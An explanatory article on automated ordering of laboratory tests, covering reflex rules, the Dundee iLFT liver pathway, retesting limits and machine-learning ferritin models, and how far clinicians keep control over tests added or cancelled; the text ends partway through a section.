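# Automated ordering of laboratory tests by AI-enabled laboratory systems, and how far clinicians keep control of it

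## What does it mean for a laboratory system to order a test?

Automated test ordering is the use of software to decide, or help decide, which laboratory tests to run on a patient's sample. Laboratories have used a simple form of it for decades, following rules that people write in advance, such as running a second test on the same tube if the first result is abnormal. Newer systems base their choices on past patient records, and some use language models to write orders. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi, Ding and colleagues, 2013) describes laboratory testing as the most common medical activity and cites an estimate of four to five billion tests a year in the United States.

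Two computer systems handle an order. Clinicians enter most requests in the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds their notes, prescriptions and results. The laboratory's own system, the laboratory information system (LIS), receives the request, directs the sample to the right analyser (the machine that does the measuring) and releases the result. MLO's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory information systems* (2026), a trade-magazine article, reprints a list of fifteen LIS functions that dates back to 1985 and runs from registering requests through printing labels to billing. The list does not include choosing tests, and its functions presuppose that the ordering clinician, the doctor or other authorised professional in whose name the request goes out, has already chosen them.

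### From request to result

Suppose a general practitioner suspects that a patient who is tired and gaining weight has an underactive thyroid. The usual first test measures thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the pituitary gland releases to stimulate the thyroid. At several points between that suspicion and the final report, software can change which tests the laboratory runs.

The earliest influence a laboratory system can have on an order comes before the doctor has picked any tests. Order screens group tests into profiles that doctors can request with one click, and the contents of a profile affect what they order. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* (Mrazek, Haschke-Becher and colleagues, 2021) reports that monthly orders for two heart markers at three cardiology wards in Salzburg fell by 66% and 76% after the hospital removed them from the profiles and circulated guidance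 on their use. Doctors could still order both tests separately.

The clinician next chooses a test. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a specification called CDS Hooks that lets an EHR call on decision-support software while the clinician works. HL7's *order-select* covers the time between selecting an order, including a laboratory order, and signing it. HL7's *Order Sign* covers the point at which the clinician is ready to sign. According to HL7's *CRDHooksResponseBase*, the software replies with an on-screen card that can hold information, links, and suggested actions, which apply only if the user selects them. For the tired patient, a card might show that a colleague measured TSH two weeks ago. A repeat now would fall inside the minimum retesting interval, the shortest gap after which a repeat is normally useful.

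Once the doctor signs, the request goes to the LIS and a nurse draws the blood. The LIS can still reject a test. A Salzburg hospital's LIS rejected requests for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, made within 60 days of the previous test. The report gave the reason and the earlier result, and advised the doctor to phone if the case was special. Mrazek and colleagues note that when a test is cancelled this late, the patient may have given blood for nothing. The LIS can also add a test the doctor did not request. One laboratory in their review added calcium to primary-care requests for patients over 45 who had no calcium result from the previous three years, and found several cases of overactive parathyroid glands.

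Then the analyser measures TSH. If the value falls outside set limits, the LIS requests a test for free T4, the unbound form of the thyroid's main hormone, on the serum left in the tube. A laboratory specialist may review the case and add something further before the report goes out. The report arrives in the EHR, where a new result can trigger new suggestions.

### Reflex and reflective tests, fixed rules and trained models

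The free T4 in this example is a reflex test. Okonkwo (2026), in *Evidence-Based Laboratory Testing Algorithms*, defines reflex testing as a second test that is generated automatically, without a separate request, when the first result meets preset criteria.

If the TSH comes back normal, the LIS adds nothing. But a laboratory specialist might notice from earlier hormone results that the pituitary might be failing, in which case a normal TSH is little evidence of normal thyroid function, and add free T4. This is the same test on the same tube as when the LIS adds it, but it is called a reflective test because a specialist adds it after reading the results together with what is known about the patient.

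A second distinction is where the condition for adding a test comes from. "If TSH is abnormal, measure free T4" is a fixed rule that people wrote and anyone can read. A trained model's rule comes from past patient data. The model might combine age, current drugs and earlier results, in a way nobody wrote out, into a probability of, say, 0.3 that free T4 would be abnormal. The laboratory would choose the threshold above which that probability triggers a suggestion or an order.

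Adding tests automatically does not always increase testing. Many doctors used to request TSH and the thyroid hormones together, to be safe. In one programme that Mrazek and colleagues describe, the median number of free T4 tests per week fell from 90 to 78 after a campaign of talks and emails, but the drop was not statistically significant. The median then fell to 59 once the laboratory used a rule to add free T4 when TSH was abnormal.

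### Four degrees of control

None of these terms specifies how much control the clinician has. A trained model may only display advice on a screen, while a fixed rule may commit the laboratory to a test before anyone has looked at the case. The table sorts orders by what has to happen before the test goes ahead. In every row, "override" means that a clinician refuses, cancels or changes what the system proposed or ordered.

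| Degree of control | What the clinician sees, and when | What the clinician can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested order | Advice to order or omit a test, usually while choosing or signing | Everything. If the clinician does nothing, the advice has no effect |
| Drafted order | A completed order awaiting signature | The whole order, up to the signature |
| Automatic order under a standing approval | The stated conditions, at the time of approval; for this patient, often only the result | The rule, for future patients. For this patient, seldom more than the use of the result |
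| Automatic order without a standing approval | The result, with no earlier notice that such a rule or model was running | Nothing in advance. The clinician can only object afterwards |

The clinician still makes the decision whether the system suggests an order or drafts one, but the two differ in what the clinician has to do. A suggested test is ordered only if the clinician acts on the suggestion, whereas a drafted order may be one of ten that a single signature releases, so the clinician has to remove it to sign the others without it.

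A standing approval is advance permission to do a test on every patient who meets stated conditions. It does not depend on software. In *Exploration of reasons for primary care testing (the Why Test study)* (Watson, Burrell and colleagues, 2023), clinicians in 57 UK general practices reviewed the records of 2,572 patients who had blood tests in April 2021. For 19.4% of the patients, the decision to test came from a practice protocol. The ordering clinicians' control depends on whether they knew the conditions and accepted them, which varies a good deal between laboratories.

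The official vocabulary for electronic requests makes similar distinctions. HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023) lists codes for the "degree of authority/intentionality" behind a request. A "proposal" is a suggestion, made by someone or something, that doesn't authorise anyone to act, whereas an "order" does. IHE's *Imaging ServiceRequest intent Value Set* (2024), a draft guide for radiology that reuses the HL7 codes, also includes the "reflex-order", an automatically generated authorisation that supplements a parent one. On that reading, the authority for the free T4 test comes from the doctor's order for TSH. The calcium test in patients over 45 fits the definition less well, because it used blood drawn for the doctor's request, but no result from that request gave a reason to measure calcium.

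The technical means for automatic orders also exist. In a proposal on its issue tracker, HL7 separates card suggestions, which wait for a user, from "system actions", which apply without one. Decision-support software sends both in the same reply. The proposal discusses insurance-coverage information rather than laboratory tests, but Redox's *CDSHooks order-sign-response*, technical documentation from a company that connects health-record systems, gives create, update and delete as examples of actions that a service may propose to apply by itself. Neither source shows that hospitals use system actions for laboratory orders, but they do mean that changing a system from suggesting tests to ordering them can be a matter of configuration.

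Claims about "autonomous" laboratories tend to blur these degrees. In the MLO article, a marketing executive predicts that AI-enhanced systems will "autonomously manage reflex testing" and help with a shortage of laboratory staff. Reflex testing has been automatic since long before anyone called it AI. It is unclear whether a trained model will set the conditions for it, and the article gives no example of a laboratory where one does.

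### Why an added test escapes notice

A laboratory can add a test to blood it already has without a second needle, a new appointment or a new form. The added test is also cheap: the savings that Pinto and Dourado (2026) calculated for a Portuguese hospital network, in *Laboratory Test Overuse and Compliance With Minimum Retesting Intervals*, imply that the reagents for one free T4 cost about €1.23. *Managing laboratory test ordering* (2024) places laboratory tests among the "little ticket" items of medicine, which are cheap individually but expensive in bulk. A doctor who had to call the patient back for another blood draw would probably stop to ask whether the result was worth having, but nobody has occasion to ask this when the laboratory adds a test. The first sign of the test is an extra line in the report, which the doctor may mistake for part of the original request or not read at all.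 Mrazek and colleagues warn that laboratories must make sure such results are not overlooked.

A doctor who paused to decide whether to order free T4 would ask whether the patient already takes thyroid hormone, whether another illness has disturbed her TSH, and whether the result would change her treatment. The reflex rule uses only the TSH result, so an automatic response to a pattern in the data replaces a judgement about one patient. For free T4 the loss is probably slight, since most doctors would have made the same choice. The loss is greater when the result has more serious consequences for the patient. Mrazek and colleagues report that physicians who answered a questionnaire about reflective testing generally liked it, but wanted the laboratory to consult them before adding a pregnancy test or PSA, a marker used in looking for prostate cancer. With a trained model, the pattern may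 involve dozens of inputs, and neither the doctor nor the laboratory may be able to describe it.

### How often clinicians order wrongly

The opposing concern is that clinicians, left to themselves, order useless tests and omit needed ones. Two figures are often cited in support: 20.6% of tests are unnecessary, and 44.8% of needed tests are never done. *An Automated Clinical Laboratory Decision Support System for Test Utilization* (Beqaj, Shrestha and Hamill, 2025) cites both and adds that at least 20% of the four to five billion annual orders in the United States are inappropriate. The article promotes ordering software from Beqaj's company.

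All these numbers come from the meta-analysis by Zhi and colleagues, which pooled 42 studies published between 1997 and 2012 and is much more careful than the claims people base on it. Overuse is the number of unneeded tests divided by all tests ordered, while underuse is the number of missing tests divided by all tests that were indicated, so it does not follow that doctors omit tests twice as often as they order unneeded ones. The underuse figure is based on 18 measurements from eight studies. The 20.6% overuse rate can't simply be applied to billions of American orders either, because only 17 of the 114 measurements of overuse came from the United States, and the rate was 10.2% for the high-volume tests that make up most of a laboratory's work. The criterion for judging a test made an even larger difference. Overuse was 44.2% in studies that counted a test as wrong unless there was a clear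 reason for it, and 12.0% in studies that counted it as right unless there was a reason against it.

More recent studies address narrower questions. Pinto and Dourado analysed 3.0 million tests from 2023 and 2024 in three hospitals and 14 primary care centres, none of which had any automatic limit on repeats. Of these tests, 21.4% were done before the recommended interval had passed: 6.7% in primary care, 15.4% in hospital outpatient clinics, and 31.4% among inpatients and emergency patients. For free T4 the figure was 4.2%. The study measured only the time between tests and did not use medical records. It counted any inpatient's second blood count within four days as wasted, even if the patient was bleeding, so the hospital figure must include repeats that a doctor had good reason to order. It also leaves out unnecessary first tests. *Evaluation and cost estimation of laboratory test overuse*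 (2020) found that 14.2% of 5.7 million requests at an Italian university hospital broke the hospital's ordering rules.

The audit by Watson and colleagues did use patients' records. The reviewing clinicians thought every test necessary in 74.9% of patients, some but not all in 20.9%, and none in 4.2%. Each judgment was one colleague's opinion, formed with the test results in view, and Watson and colleagues call these judgments exploratory. Hindsight is hard to avoid in such reviews. *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care* (2018) points out that it may only become clear later, if ever, that a decision to test was inappropriate.

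Omitted tests are harder to count because they leave no record in the laboratory. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 patients admitted to Swiss internal medicine wards in 2022. They found a missed or late diagnosis in 52 patients. In 31 of them (about 9% of all patients reviewed), a failure or delay in ordering a needed test had contributed. These tests include scans as well as blood work. The judgements are also uncertain, because the two reviewers, working separately, agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and most of the others were identified through discussion.

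The evidence is firmer where a guideline specifies which patients need which tests. People who start antipsychotic drugs should have baseline blood tests, because the drugs can disturb blood sugar and fats. *Monitoring Rates for Metabolic Syndrome in Adults Treated With Atypical Antipsychotics* (2026) reports that 12.66% of the 18,963 patients in British Columbia who were new to these drugs in the period after the pandemic had any of the recommended baseline tests. Spotting a missing test takes no fine judgement about the individual patient, because the new prescription is the reason for the test.

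## How do fixed rules add and cancel tests, and what has the clinician agreed to?

Liver results are another area where a missing test is fairly easy to spot. General practitioners (GPs) request liver function tests, which measure enzymes and other substances in the blood, for many complaints, and roughly a fifth of first results are abnormal. A study of more than 95,000 patients in Tayside, the area around Dundee in Scotland, found that only half of those with an abnormal result were tested further. The local laboratory and liver specialists responded with a set of fixed rules called intelligent liver function testing (iLFT), which its developers Nobes, Leith and colleagues describe in *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)* (2024).

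### A liver request in Dundee

A GP requests iLFT on the same screen as the ordinary liver panel. The screen prompts the GP to enter the patient's body mass index, whether weekly alcohol intake has exceeded 14 units in the past six months, and whether the patient has features of metabolic syndrome (a cluster of conditions that includes obesity, high blood pressure and raised blood sugar). The GP then takes three tubes of blood to cover the tests that might follow.

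The laboratory runs the liver panel first and stops there if every result falls within set limits. If any result falls outside them, the LIS usually adds a full set of tests for causes of liver disease, including hepatitis B and C, iron overload, antibodies against the patient's own tissues, and a low level of the protein alpha-1 antitrypsin, which can be inherited. The LIS also calculates scores that estimate fibrosis (scarring of the liver). If a score is high or unclear, it adds the Enhanced Liver Fibrosis (ELF) test, a more direct and more expensive measure. Some milder abnormalities lead to fewer tests. For example, if bilirubin alone is slightly raised, the LIS adds only two tests, which can show whether the patient probably has Gilbert syndrome, a harmless inherited condition.

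Further rules combine these results with the GP's answers and select one or more of 33 outcomes. Each outcome adds a short comment to the report, with a link to a management plan that gives the probable diagnosis, any follow-up tests, and whether the patient should go to a liver clinic. The added blood tests are therefore ordered automatically, but the GP can ignore the advice on diagnosis and referral.

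The developers compared the criteria behind these rules with liver specialists' reading of 323 patients' case notes. The criteria matched the specialists' diagnosis in 82.4% of cases and their referral decision in 91.3%. In 1.5% of cases, following the criteria would have left a patient with the GP when the specialist wanted a hospital assessment.

### The trial

In *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Dillon, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested the system on patients in six general practices in 2015 and 2016. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which each practice starts using the new system on a randomly chosen date and is compared with itself in the months before. GPs could choose iLFT for patients aged 18 to 75 who had no known liver disease and gave consent. The researchers recruited 229 patients, of whom 64 had abnormal results. The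 comparison group was 490 patients with abnormal results from the six months before, whose records the researchers reviewed afterwards.

*Intelligent liver function testing (iLFT) pathway* (2026), an assessment by the Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG), reports that diagnoses of liver disease rose by 43% with iLFT (95% confidence interval 27% to 59%). The main reason is that GPs in the comparison group had left 59% of abnormal results uninvestigated, whereas iLFT investigated every abnormal result.

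The size of the increase is less certain than the interval suggests. GPs decided which patients to enter, and according to SHTG they entered only about 13% of those eligible, while the comparison group included everyone. If GPs tended to pick patients whose livers already worried them, the trial would have found more disease in the iLFT group even without the extra tests. The trial is good evidence that more patients received a diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the diagnoses were right, because the researchers counted the diagnosis that the GP had recorded six months later, after reading a report that suggested one. A GP who copied a wrong suggestion into the notes would have added to the count.

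iLFT cost more at first, at £328 per patient over six months against £185 for usual care. Dividing the difference by the gain in the probability of a correct diagnosis, which was about a half, gives roughly the £284 per correct diagnosis that Dillon and colleagues report. They also report a saving of £3,216 per patient over a lifetime. That figure comes from a model in which earlier diagnosis leads to less advanced disease, and SHTG considers the pathway's effect on illness and death unclear.

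Dillon and colleagues had expected iLFT to reduce GP consultations. Instead, visits before a diagnosis doubled and visits after one rose about three and a half times. The odds of referral to hospital rose more than eightfold, although with so few patients the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to 36-fold. More visits and referrals would be expected if the system finds disease that GPs used to miss, but a GP who ticks the box also takes on more work and creates more for the hospital.

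### Routine use since 2018

NHS Tayside, the regional health service, made iLFT available to all its GPs in August 2018. GPs requested 11,043 iLFTs in the first three years, and about 80% of these led to further tests. Dela Cruz (2024) reports in *Intelligent test platform improves chronic liver disease diagnosis, management in primary care* that the total had reached 26,459 after five years, and that 68.3% of these had led to further tests. Nobes and colleagues had expected the share to fall, because GPs at first used iLFT mainly to follow up results they already knew were abnormal.

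In the first three years the rules advised GPs to consider referring 2,837 patients, a quarter of all requests. Nobes and colleagues are too generous in taking this to suggest that the other 74.3% could safely avoid a hospital referral. A fifth of the requests had needed no further testing, and the figure is based on what the rules recommended, with no information on how the patients later fared. GPs seem to like the system. In a survey a year after launch, 95 of the 97 respondents who had used it said they would recommend it.

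Laboratories in County Durham and Cumbria now offer iLFT, and several other Scottish health boards are preparing to. SHTG estimates that it adds £22,879 to spending for every 1,000 requests. The reagents for one request cost £0.73 if all the results are normal and £195.96 if the patient has the full range of antibody tests, so a GP can't know in advance how large an order will be.

### What "expert system" means

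Nobes and colleagues call iLFT an "expert system" and class it as artificial intelligence, which they define broadly as software that mimics human intelligence. In an expert system, people write the decision rules. The term therefore implies that specialists worked out the logic and that the same test results and GP answers will always produce the same outcome. It does not imply that the software learned its rules from patient records or will improve with use, and it does not settle whether fixed rules count as AI in law.

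According to Nobes and colleagues, none of the British pathways for detecting liver disease used machine learning in 2024. But *Upcoming therapies for steatotic liver disease*, a review of treatments for fatty liver disease, groups iLFT, one of these pathways, with "other AI-driven triage tools".

People can still derive a fixed rule from data. The developers noticed in the iLFT database that patients over 40 with a high platelet count and a raised level of the liver enzyme alkaline phosphatase often turned out to have cancer. When they checked this in another 71,652 patients, 30.6% of those with the combination had cancer. They then wrote a new outcome that advises the GP to consider cancer and request suitable tests. A trained model might have found the same pattern, but here a person decided to act on it, and any doctor can read the two cut-off values and disagree with them.

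Rules that people can read may still be wrong. In the first three years, iLFT reported a possible alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency 550 times. Liver disease from this cause is rare, so Nobes and colleagues suspect many false positives, each of which sends a sample to an outside laboratory and may worry the patient needlessly. They are considering a lower cut-off, and because the rule is explicit, they know which number to change.

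The rules also depend on what the GP enters. The most common outcome was an abnormal enzyme result with no cause found and no significant scarring. A local audit concluded that most of these patients probably had fatty liver disease. In many cases the rules had missed it because the GP had not ticked metabolic syndrome.

### What the GP has agreed to

A GP who requests iLFT has decided to do so for a particular patient, knowing that abnormal results will lead to further tests. A GP who doesn't want those tests can request the ordinary panel. The free T4 and calcium rules described earlier offer no such choice, and the doctor may not know they exist.

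Even so, the GP agrees to iLFT only in outline. For alanine aminotransferase (ALT), the enzyme that most often triggers the extra tests, the laboratory's usual upper limit is 55 units per litre, but iLFT uses 30. An ALT of 40 would be normal on the ordinary panel but would trigger a full set of hepatitis, antibody and iron tests on iLFT. Good arguments support the lower limit, as the usual one probably reflects reference groups that included people with undiagnosed liver disease. But a GP who has not read the details is unlikely to guess that the same result counts as normal on one request and abnormal on the other.

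The tests included in a request also change over time. The laboratory added ELF in July 2020, so GPs who kept requesting iLFT were now also ordering a test it had not included when they started. Around the same time, with the liver clinic's waiting list growing during the pandemic, the laboratory ran ELF on frozen serum from 602 patients whom iLFT had referred because their fibrosis scores were unclear. The service then took 40.6% of them off the list. It sent each an explanatory letter, and they could ask to go back on. These patients' GPs had requested iLFT before it included ELF. Using the added test to decide whether a patient saw a specialist went far beyond the few follow-up tests on an abnormal result that the GPs had agreed to.

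Laboratories can tell clinicians more about reflex tests at the time of ordering. *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* (Krasowski, Chudzik and colleagues, 2015) describes changes to the ordering system at the University of Iowa's hospital. One change was a warning that told the doctor when a test sent to an outside laboratory might trigger reflex tests, which can cost far more than the original test.

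A Spanish laboratory's "initial study of anemia" works much like iLFT. The doctor orders the study, the laboratory does a blood count, and the LIS adds further tests by fixed rules only if the patient is anaemic. Mrazek and colleagues report that 20% of these requests showed anaemia. The laboratory did no follow-up tests for the other 80%, whereas doctors had previously often ordered those tests with the blood count because they couldn't know the result in advance.

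The anaemia order reduced testing because doctors in Spain had often ordered all the tests at the start. iLFT increased testing because doctors in Tayside had tended to do nothing about an abnormal result. In both cases the doctor's request covers tests that depend on a result nobody has seen yet, which seems to be what many doctors want when they write "check for anaemia". Such a request is a better basis for an automatic order than a rule that the laboratory applies to everyone.

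### Cancelling tests by rule

Rules that cancel tests seldom come with an opt-in, since a doctor who agreed that a test was unnecessary would not have ordered it. The least controversial rules block exact duplicates. At Iowa, a doctor might order a separate glucose test along with a panel that already included glucose. The hospital's software at first warned doctors and let them cancel one of the two, but they overrode the warning more than 95% of the time. In October 2009 the hospital began cancelling such duplicates automatically. Doctors seem to lose nothing by this, as the laboratory still measures glucose once. For other tests, a high override rate would be a poor reason to remove the choice, because it might mean that the warnings were wrong.

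Minimum retesting intervals are harder to judge, because a patient's condition can change between two samples. Mrazek and colleagues collected results from several hospitals that enforce them in the LIS:

| Test | Shortest interval | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ferritin, a measure of iron stores | 3 days for inpatients, 3 months for outpatients | The laboratory left out 3.9% of inpatient and 12% of outpatient requests |
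| HbA1c (the Salzburg rule) | 60 days | Measurements fell by 15.8%; the share done too early fell from 15% to 1.1% |
| C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation | 48 hours | Requests fell by 7.0% and tests done by 12.3% |

In the last two rows, doctors responded differently to the rules. They requested C-reactive protein less often once the rule was in place, which suggests that some of them had accepted it. A doctor who wanted an early repeat of that test had to persuade a consultant microbiologist. Doctors ordered HbA1c almost as often as before, and testing fell because the LIS rejected orders, so the fall doesn't show that they agreed with the rule. Nobody seems to know how many laboratories enforce such rules. EFLM's *A survey on minimum retesting intervals (MRIs) in clinical laboratories*, a questionnaire from the European federation of laboratory medicine, notes that adoption varies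 widely and that there is little data.

Genetic tests show why doctors need a way to override the rule. An inherited gene variant doesn't change, so a second test for it should be unnecessary. One hospital in the review by Mrazek and colleagues blocked repeats unless the doctor phoned. It then found that 82% of the repeats were justified because the first test had failed to produce a result. The rule had checked only for an earlier test, not for a result, and the hospital later corrected it. Iowa used an alert for the same purpose, which doctors could override by giving a reason. The alert stopped 99 repeat orders and doctors overrode it seven times, five of them because the test had changed since the patient last had it.

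Doctors have a larger role when the laboratory screens requests for heparin-antibody tests. Heparin, a drug that prevents clots, occasionally makes the immune system attack the patient's platelets, which can cause dangerous clots. A blood test detects the antibodies responsible, but doctors order it for many patients who are very unlikely to have them. Cadamuro and colleagues, whose work Mrazek and colleagues summarise, built a standard four-question score into the order form, and the doctor has to answer the questions to place the order. The LIS adds up the score and either passes the request on or rejects it. If it rejects the request, it displays a message that the chance of a positive result is below 2% and that the doctor can overrule the decision.

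Testing fell by about half, and Mrazek and colleagues report no harm to patients' safety. This design has clear advantages over a retesting interval, which uses only the date of the last test. It uses the doctor's own assessment of the patient and rejects a request when the doctor's answers don't support it. The override still matters, because at a risk just under 2%, almost one in every fifty patients the rule turns away would be positive. Mrazek and colleagues don't report how often doctors used it.

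At Iowa, clinicians had some say in the rules as a group. A hospital subcommittee that included physicians from medicine, surgery and paediatrics supported the changes. This is a form of standing approval, but a doctor who joined the hospital later and finds a test missing has agreed to the rule only through colleagues. Iowa also required a specialist's permission, usually a pathologist's, for 170 expensive outside tests. The specialists did not grant 60% of the requests, and orders for these tests fell by 23%. Krasowski and colleagues count this as a success, and it may well be one, but the refusals alone don't show that the tests were unnecessary.

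### Should the laboratory change a doctor's order?

Some laboratory specialists would go well beyond blocking repeat tests. They argue that choosing and interpreting tests is their expertise, that doctors leave out needed tests as well as order useless ones, and that the laboratory works for the patient, not the ordering doctor. The strongest version of this argument is that the laboratory should try to agree changes with clinicians but have the final word on which tests to run if clinicians resist. Its supporters cite a European survey in which, they say, most clinicians would appreciate the laboratory changing their order if this benefits the patient.

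The survey is weak evidence for such a claim. In *Clinicians' and laboratory medicine specialists' views on laboratory demand management*, Ibarz, Cadamuro and colleagues report 150 responses from nine countries, 72 from laboratory specialists and 78 from clinicians. That is fewer than nine clinicians per country on average, and the researchers call the survey small-scale. Clinicians who answer a survey about laboratory demand are also probably more interested in the laboratory's help than most.

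The wording of the questionnaire is a bigger problem. It asked clinicians to answer yes or no to whether they would welcome laboratory specialists modifying their order on the basis of clinical and analytical information. "Modifying" might mean adding free T4 after an abnormal TSH result, cancelling a repeat, or replacing the test with another, and a clinician could be happy with the first but object to the others. The question didn't ask whether the laboratory should phone first. It also described a specialist who considers clinical information about the case, which is reflective testing. A yes to this is not consent to a fixed rule in the LIS, which applies to every patient without anyone reviewing the case, and still less to a trained model.

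The survey's other findings suggest that clinicians favour cooperation more than handing over the decision. All the clinicians were interested in advice on when a test is appropriate, and about 86% thought that some measures to ensure appropriate testing were necessary. However, only 60.3% took part in, or were willing to join, a group where clinicians and laboratory specialists discuss such measures, compared with 97.2% of the laboratory specialists. Some of the remaining clinicians may have worked where no such group existed, since the form also offered that answer. If clinicians are supposed to agree to the rules in these groups, many will not take part in the discussion.

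A randomised trial described by Mrazek and colleagues gives better evidence for the specialists' side. Laboratory specialists added tests and comments to GPs' requests as usual, and the trial randomised whether the GP received them. Patients' records showed significantly better management when the GP did receive them. This supports letting specialists add tests, but it provides little evidence on whether they should cancel or replace tests a doctor has ordered. In the trial, the GP also still decided what to do with the results.

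The case against rests mainly on what the laboratory doesn't know. The doctor has examined the patient, heard the story, and may have discussed which results the patient would rather not have, but little of this reaches the laboratory. The missing ticks for metabolic syndrome in Dundee show that even a short form can fail to pass on relevant facts, and with the repeated genetic tests, the doctors knew something that the people who wrote the rule had overlooked. The doctor must also explain the result and deal with whatever follows from it. Doctors' wish to be consulted before a laboratory adds a pregnancy test or PSA fits this view, since both tests can raise questions the patient is unprepared for.

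Another Spanish practice suggests a compromise. When a GP requests four or more tumour markers at once, the LIS holds the order and a laboratory specialist reads the patient's record. If the order looks inappropriate, the laboratory keeps the sample and settles the matter with the GP before deciding whether to run the tests. After three years, annual requests for four or five markers had fallen by 66%. However, every such order takes up a specialist's time, and saving that time is a major reason to automate the decision.

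## What changes when a trained model decides which test to add?

A fixed rule works well when one or two results are enough to decide whether a further test is worthwhile, but many decisions depend on more than that. Doctors usually suspect iron deficiency, for example, from the complete blood count, a routine test that measures haemoglobin and the number and size of the red cells, among other things. They then measure ferritin, because a low value virtually confirms the deficiency. No single value in the blood count can confirm or exclude it, so it is hard to write a rule for when to add ferritin. McDermott, Dighe and colleagues (2023), in *Using Machine Learning to Develop Smart Reflex Testing Protocols*, proposed "smart" reflex testing, in which a trained model makes that decision. They knew of no laboratory that added ferritin based on a blood count alone, although the Spanish anaemia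 order described above works on a similar principle.

### The ferritin study

The researchers tested the idea on past records from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and its health centres, covering 288,427 outpatient blood counts from 137,451 patients over one year. For each count, the model received the patient's age and sex, nine values from the count, and summaries of the patient's earlier results on dozens of other tests, going back two to three years. It had no information on symptoms, diagnoses or drugs. The researchers also withheld any other results from the most recent 30 days, because doctors tend to order iron tests together and a recent iron result would largely have revealed the answer.

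The model learned to predict whether a patient had a ferritin test at the same time as the blood count or in the 30 days after it, which happened for 12.2% of counts. McDermott and colleagues reasoned that a doctor who ordered ferritin after seeing the count would have been happy for the laboratory to add it. But those tests include some that doctors ordered together with the count, before anyone knew its result, so the model partly learned what doctors ask for in advance.

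The model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits on the inputs. The researchers trained it on 80% of the patients, adjusted its settings on another 10% and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different random divisions of the patients. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.731. This means that for a random pair of blood counts, one with a ferritin test and one without, the model gives the one with the test a higher probability 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities were also well calibrated. For example, about 20% of the counts given a probability of about 20% did have a ferritin test.

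McDermott and colleagues compared the model with eight simple rules of the kind a laboratory might write. The most sensitive rule adds ferritin if the haematocrit (the share of the blood that consists of red cells) or the average red cell size is low. It picked out 51% of the patients whose doctors had ordered ferritin and excluded 63% of the others. The table converts these rates and the model's into tests per 1,000 blood counts. In practice, about 122 of every 1,000 blood counts had a ferritin test.

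| Method | Ferritin tests added | Added tests that the doctor also ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: low haematocrit or small red cells | 387 | 62 (16%) |
| Model, set to find as many of the doctors' orders as the rule | 238 | 62 (26%) |
| Model, set to leave alone as many other patients as the rule | 409 | 84 (21%) |

The model clearly does better, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules. Both are scored against doctors' orders, which the model had learned to predict, while the rules look for signs of iron deficiency. If a rule catches a low haematocrit that a doctor overlooked, it counts as wrong. The table also shows that, even at best, about three quarters of the model's added tests would go to patients whose doctors had not ordered ferritin. These tests might be wasteful or might make up for doctors' omissions.

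To find out which, the researchers reviewed patients' notes. They selected the 200 cases where the model had given the highest probability to a ferritin test that nobody ordered, and the 200 where it had given the lowest probability to one that a doctor did order. A pathologist on the team read the records of 20 random cases from each group, and a co-author read half of them. Of the 20 patients who had not been tested, the first reviewer thought the test was indicated in ten and possibly indicated in two. Some of these omissions were clearly mistakes, because a doctor's note mentioned ferritin but the order included only other iron tests. Of the 20 patients who had been tested despite the model's low probability, 15 had probably or certainly not needed it.

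This is encouraging, but 40 cases from the two extremes are a poor guide to the many patients in between. Even among the 20 additions with the highest model confidence, the pathologist thought eight were probably or certainly unnecessary.

McDermott and colleagues consider the model too inaccurate to replace doctors' ordering of ferritin in general, and suggest two narrower uses. A doctor who would otherwise order ferritin with the blood count could let the model cancel it when the probability is very low. When a doctor orders only a blood count and does not suspect iron deficiency, the model could add ferritin if the probability is very high. The first use resembles iLFT, because the doctor knowingly requests a conditional test for a particular patient. The second might catch more oversights, but the added test is less closely tied to the doctor's request, because the doctor has not thought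 about iron.

### Work since 2023

MLO's *Precision partners*, a later trade-magazine article that cites the ferritin study, describes smart reflex testing as something future laboratories could plausibly offer. Researchers also continue to study fixed rules. For example, *Projected Impact of Predefined Reflex Testing Algorithms on Thyroid Function* (Alisik, Ates and colleagues, 2026) estimates the amount of testing that preset thyroid and PSA rules would save.

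The closest successor to the Boston study is *Predicting Iron Deficiencies Using Routine Complete Blood Cell Count Parameters* (Negrini, Pighi and colleagues, 2026), from Verona. It used the records of 32,437 outpatients who had a blood count and iron tests from the same blood draw. Its models used only age, sex and seven blood count values to predict whether the ferritin result would be low, rather than whether a doctor would order the test. The best model had an AUC of 0.858. It identified 74.9% of the patients with low ferritin, and 79.1% of the patients it flagged had low ferritin. For transferrin saturation, a second iron measure, it identified only 39.3% of the patients with low values.

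A Stanford model that has come closer to clinical use predicts whether an expensive test for mutations in more than 200 genes linked to blood cancers will find one. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) trained it on 3,472 past orders and connected it to the hospital's live EHR. Each new order set off a silent alert that ran the model in the background, so the researchers could compare its prediction with the later result without affecting care. Its AUC was 0.77, about the same as the 0.78 for the haematologists responsible for the orders, even though they had met the patients and could read the notes. The model did not decide who had the gene panel, and because it ran only after someone had placed an order, the study does not cover patients whose doctors never considered the test.

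Other models address related decisions, such as whether to repeat recent blood tests when a child arrives at an emergency department (Shuchami, Lazebnik and colleagues, 2026, *Shall we repeat?*). Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, reviewed the literature on AI in clinical chemistry up to August 2026. They found that many applications still rest mainly on past records, and that evaluations in working laboratories are less common.

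### Learning from orders or from results

The Boston and Verona models are trained to predict different things, and both targets have a serious flaw. Ideally, a model would predict whether a test result would improve the patient's care, but hospital records don't contain that information. They show which tests doctors ordered and, for the patients they tested, the results.

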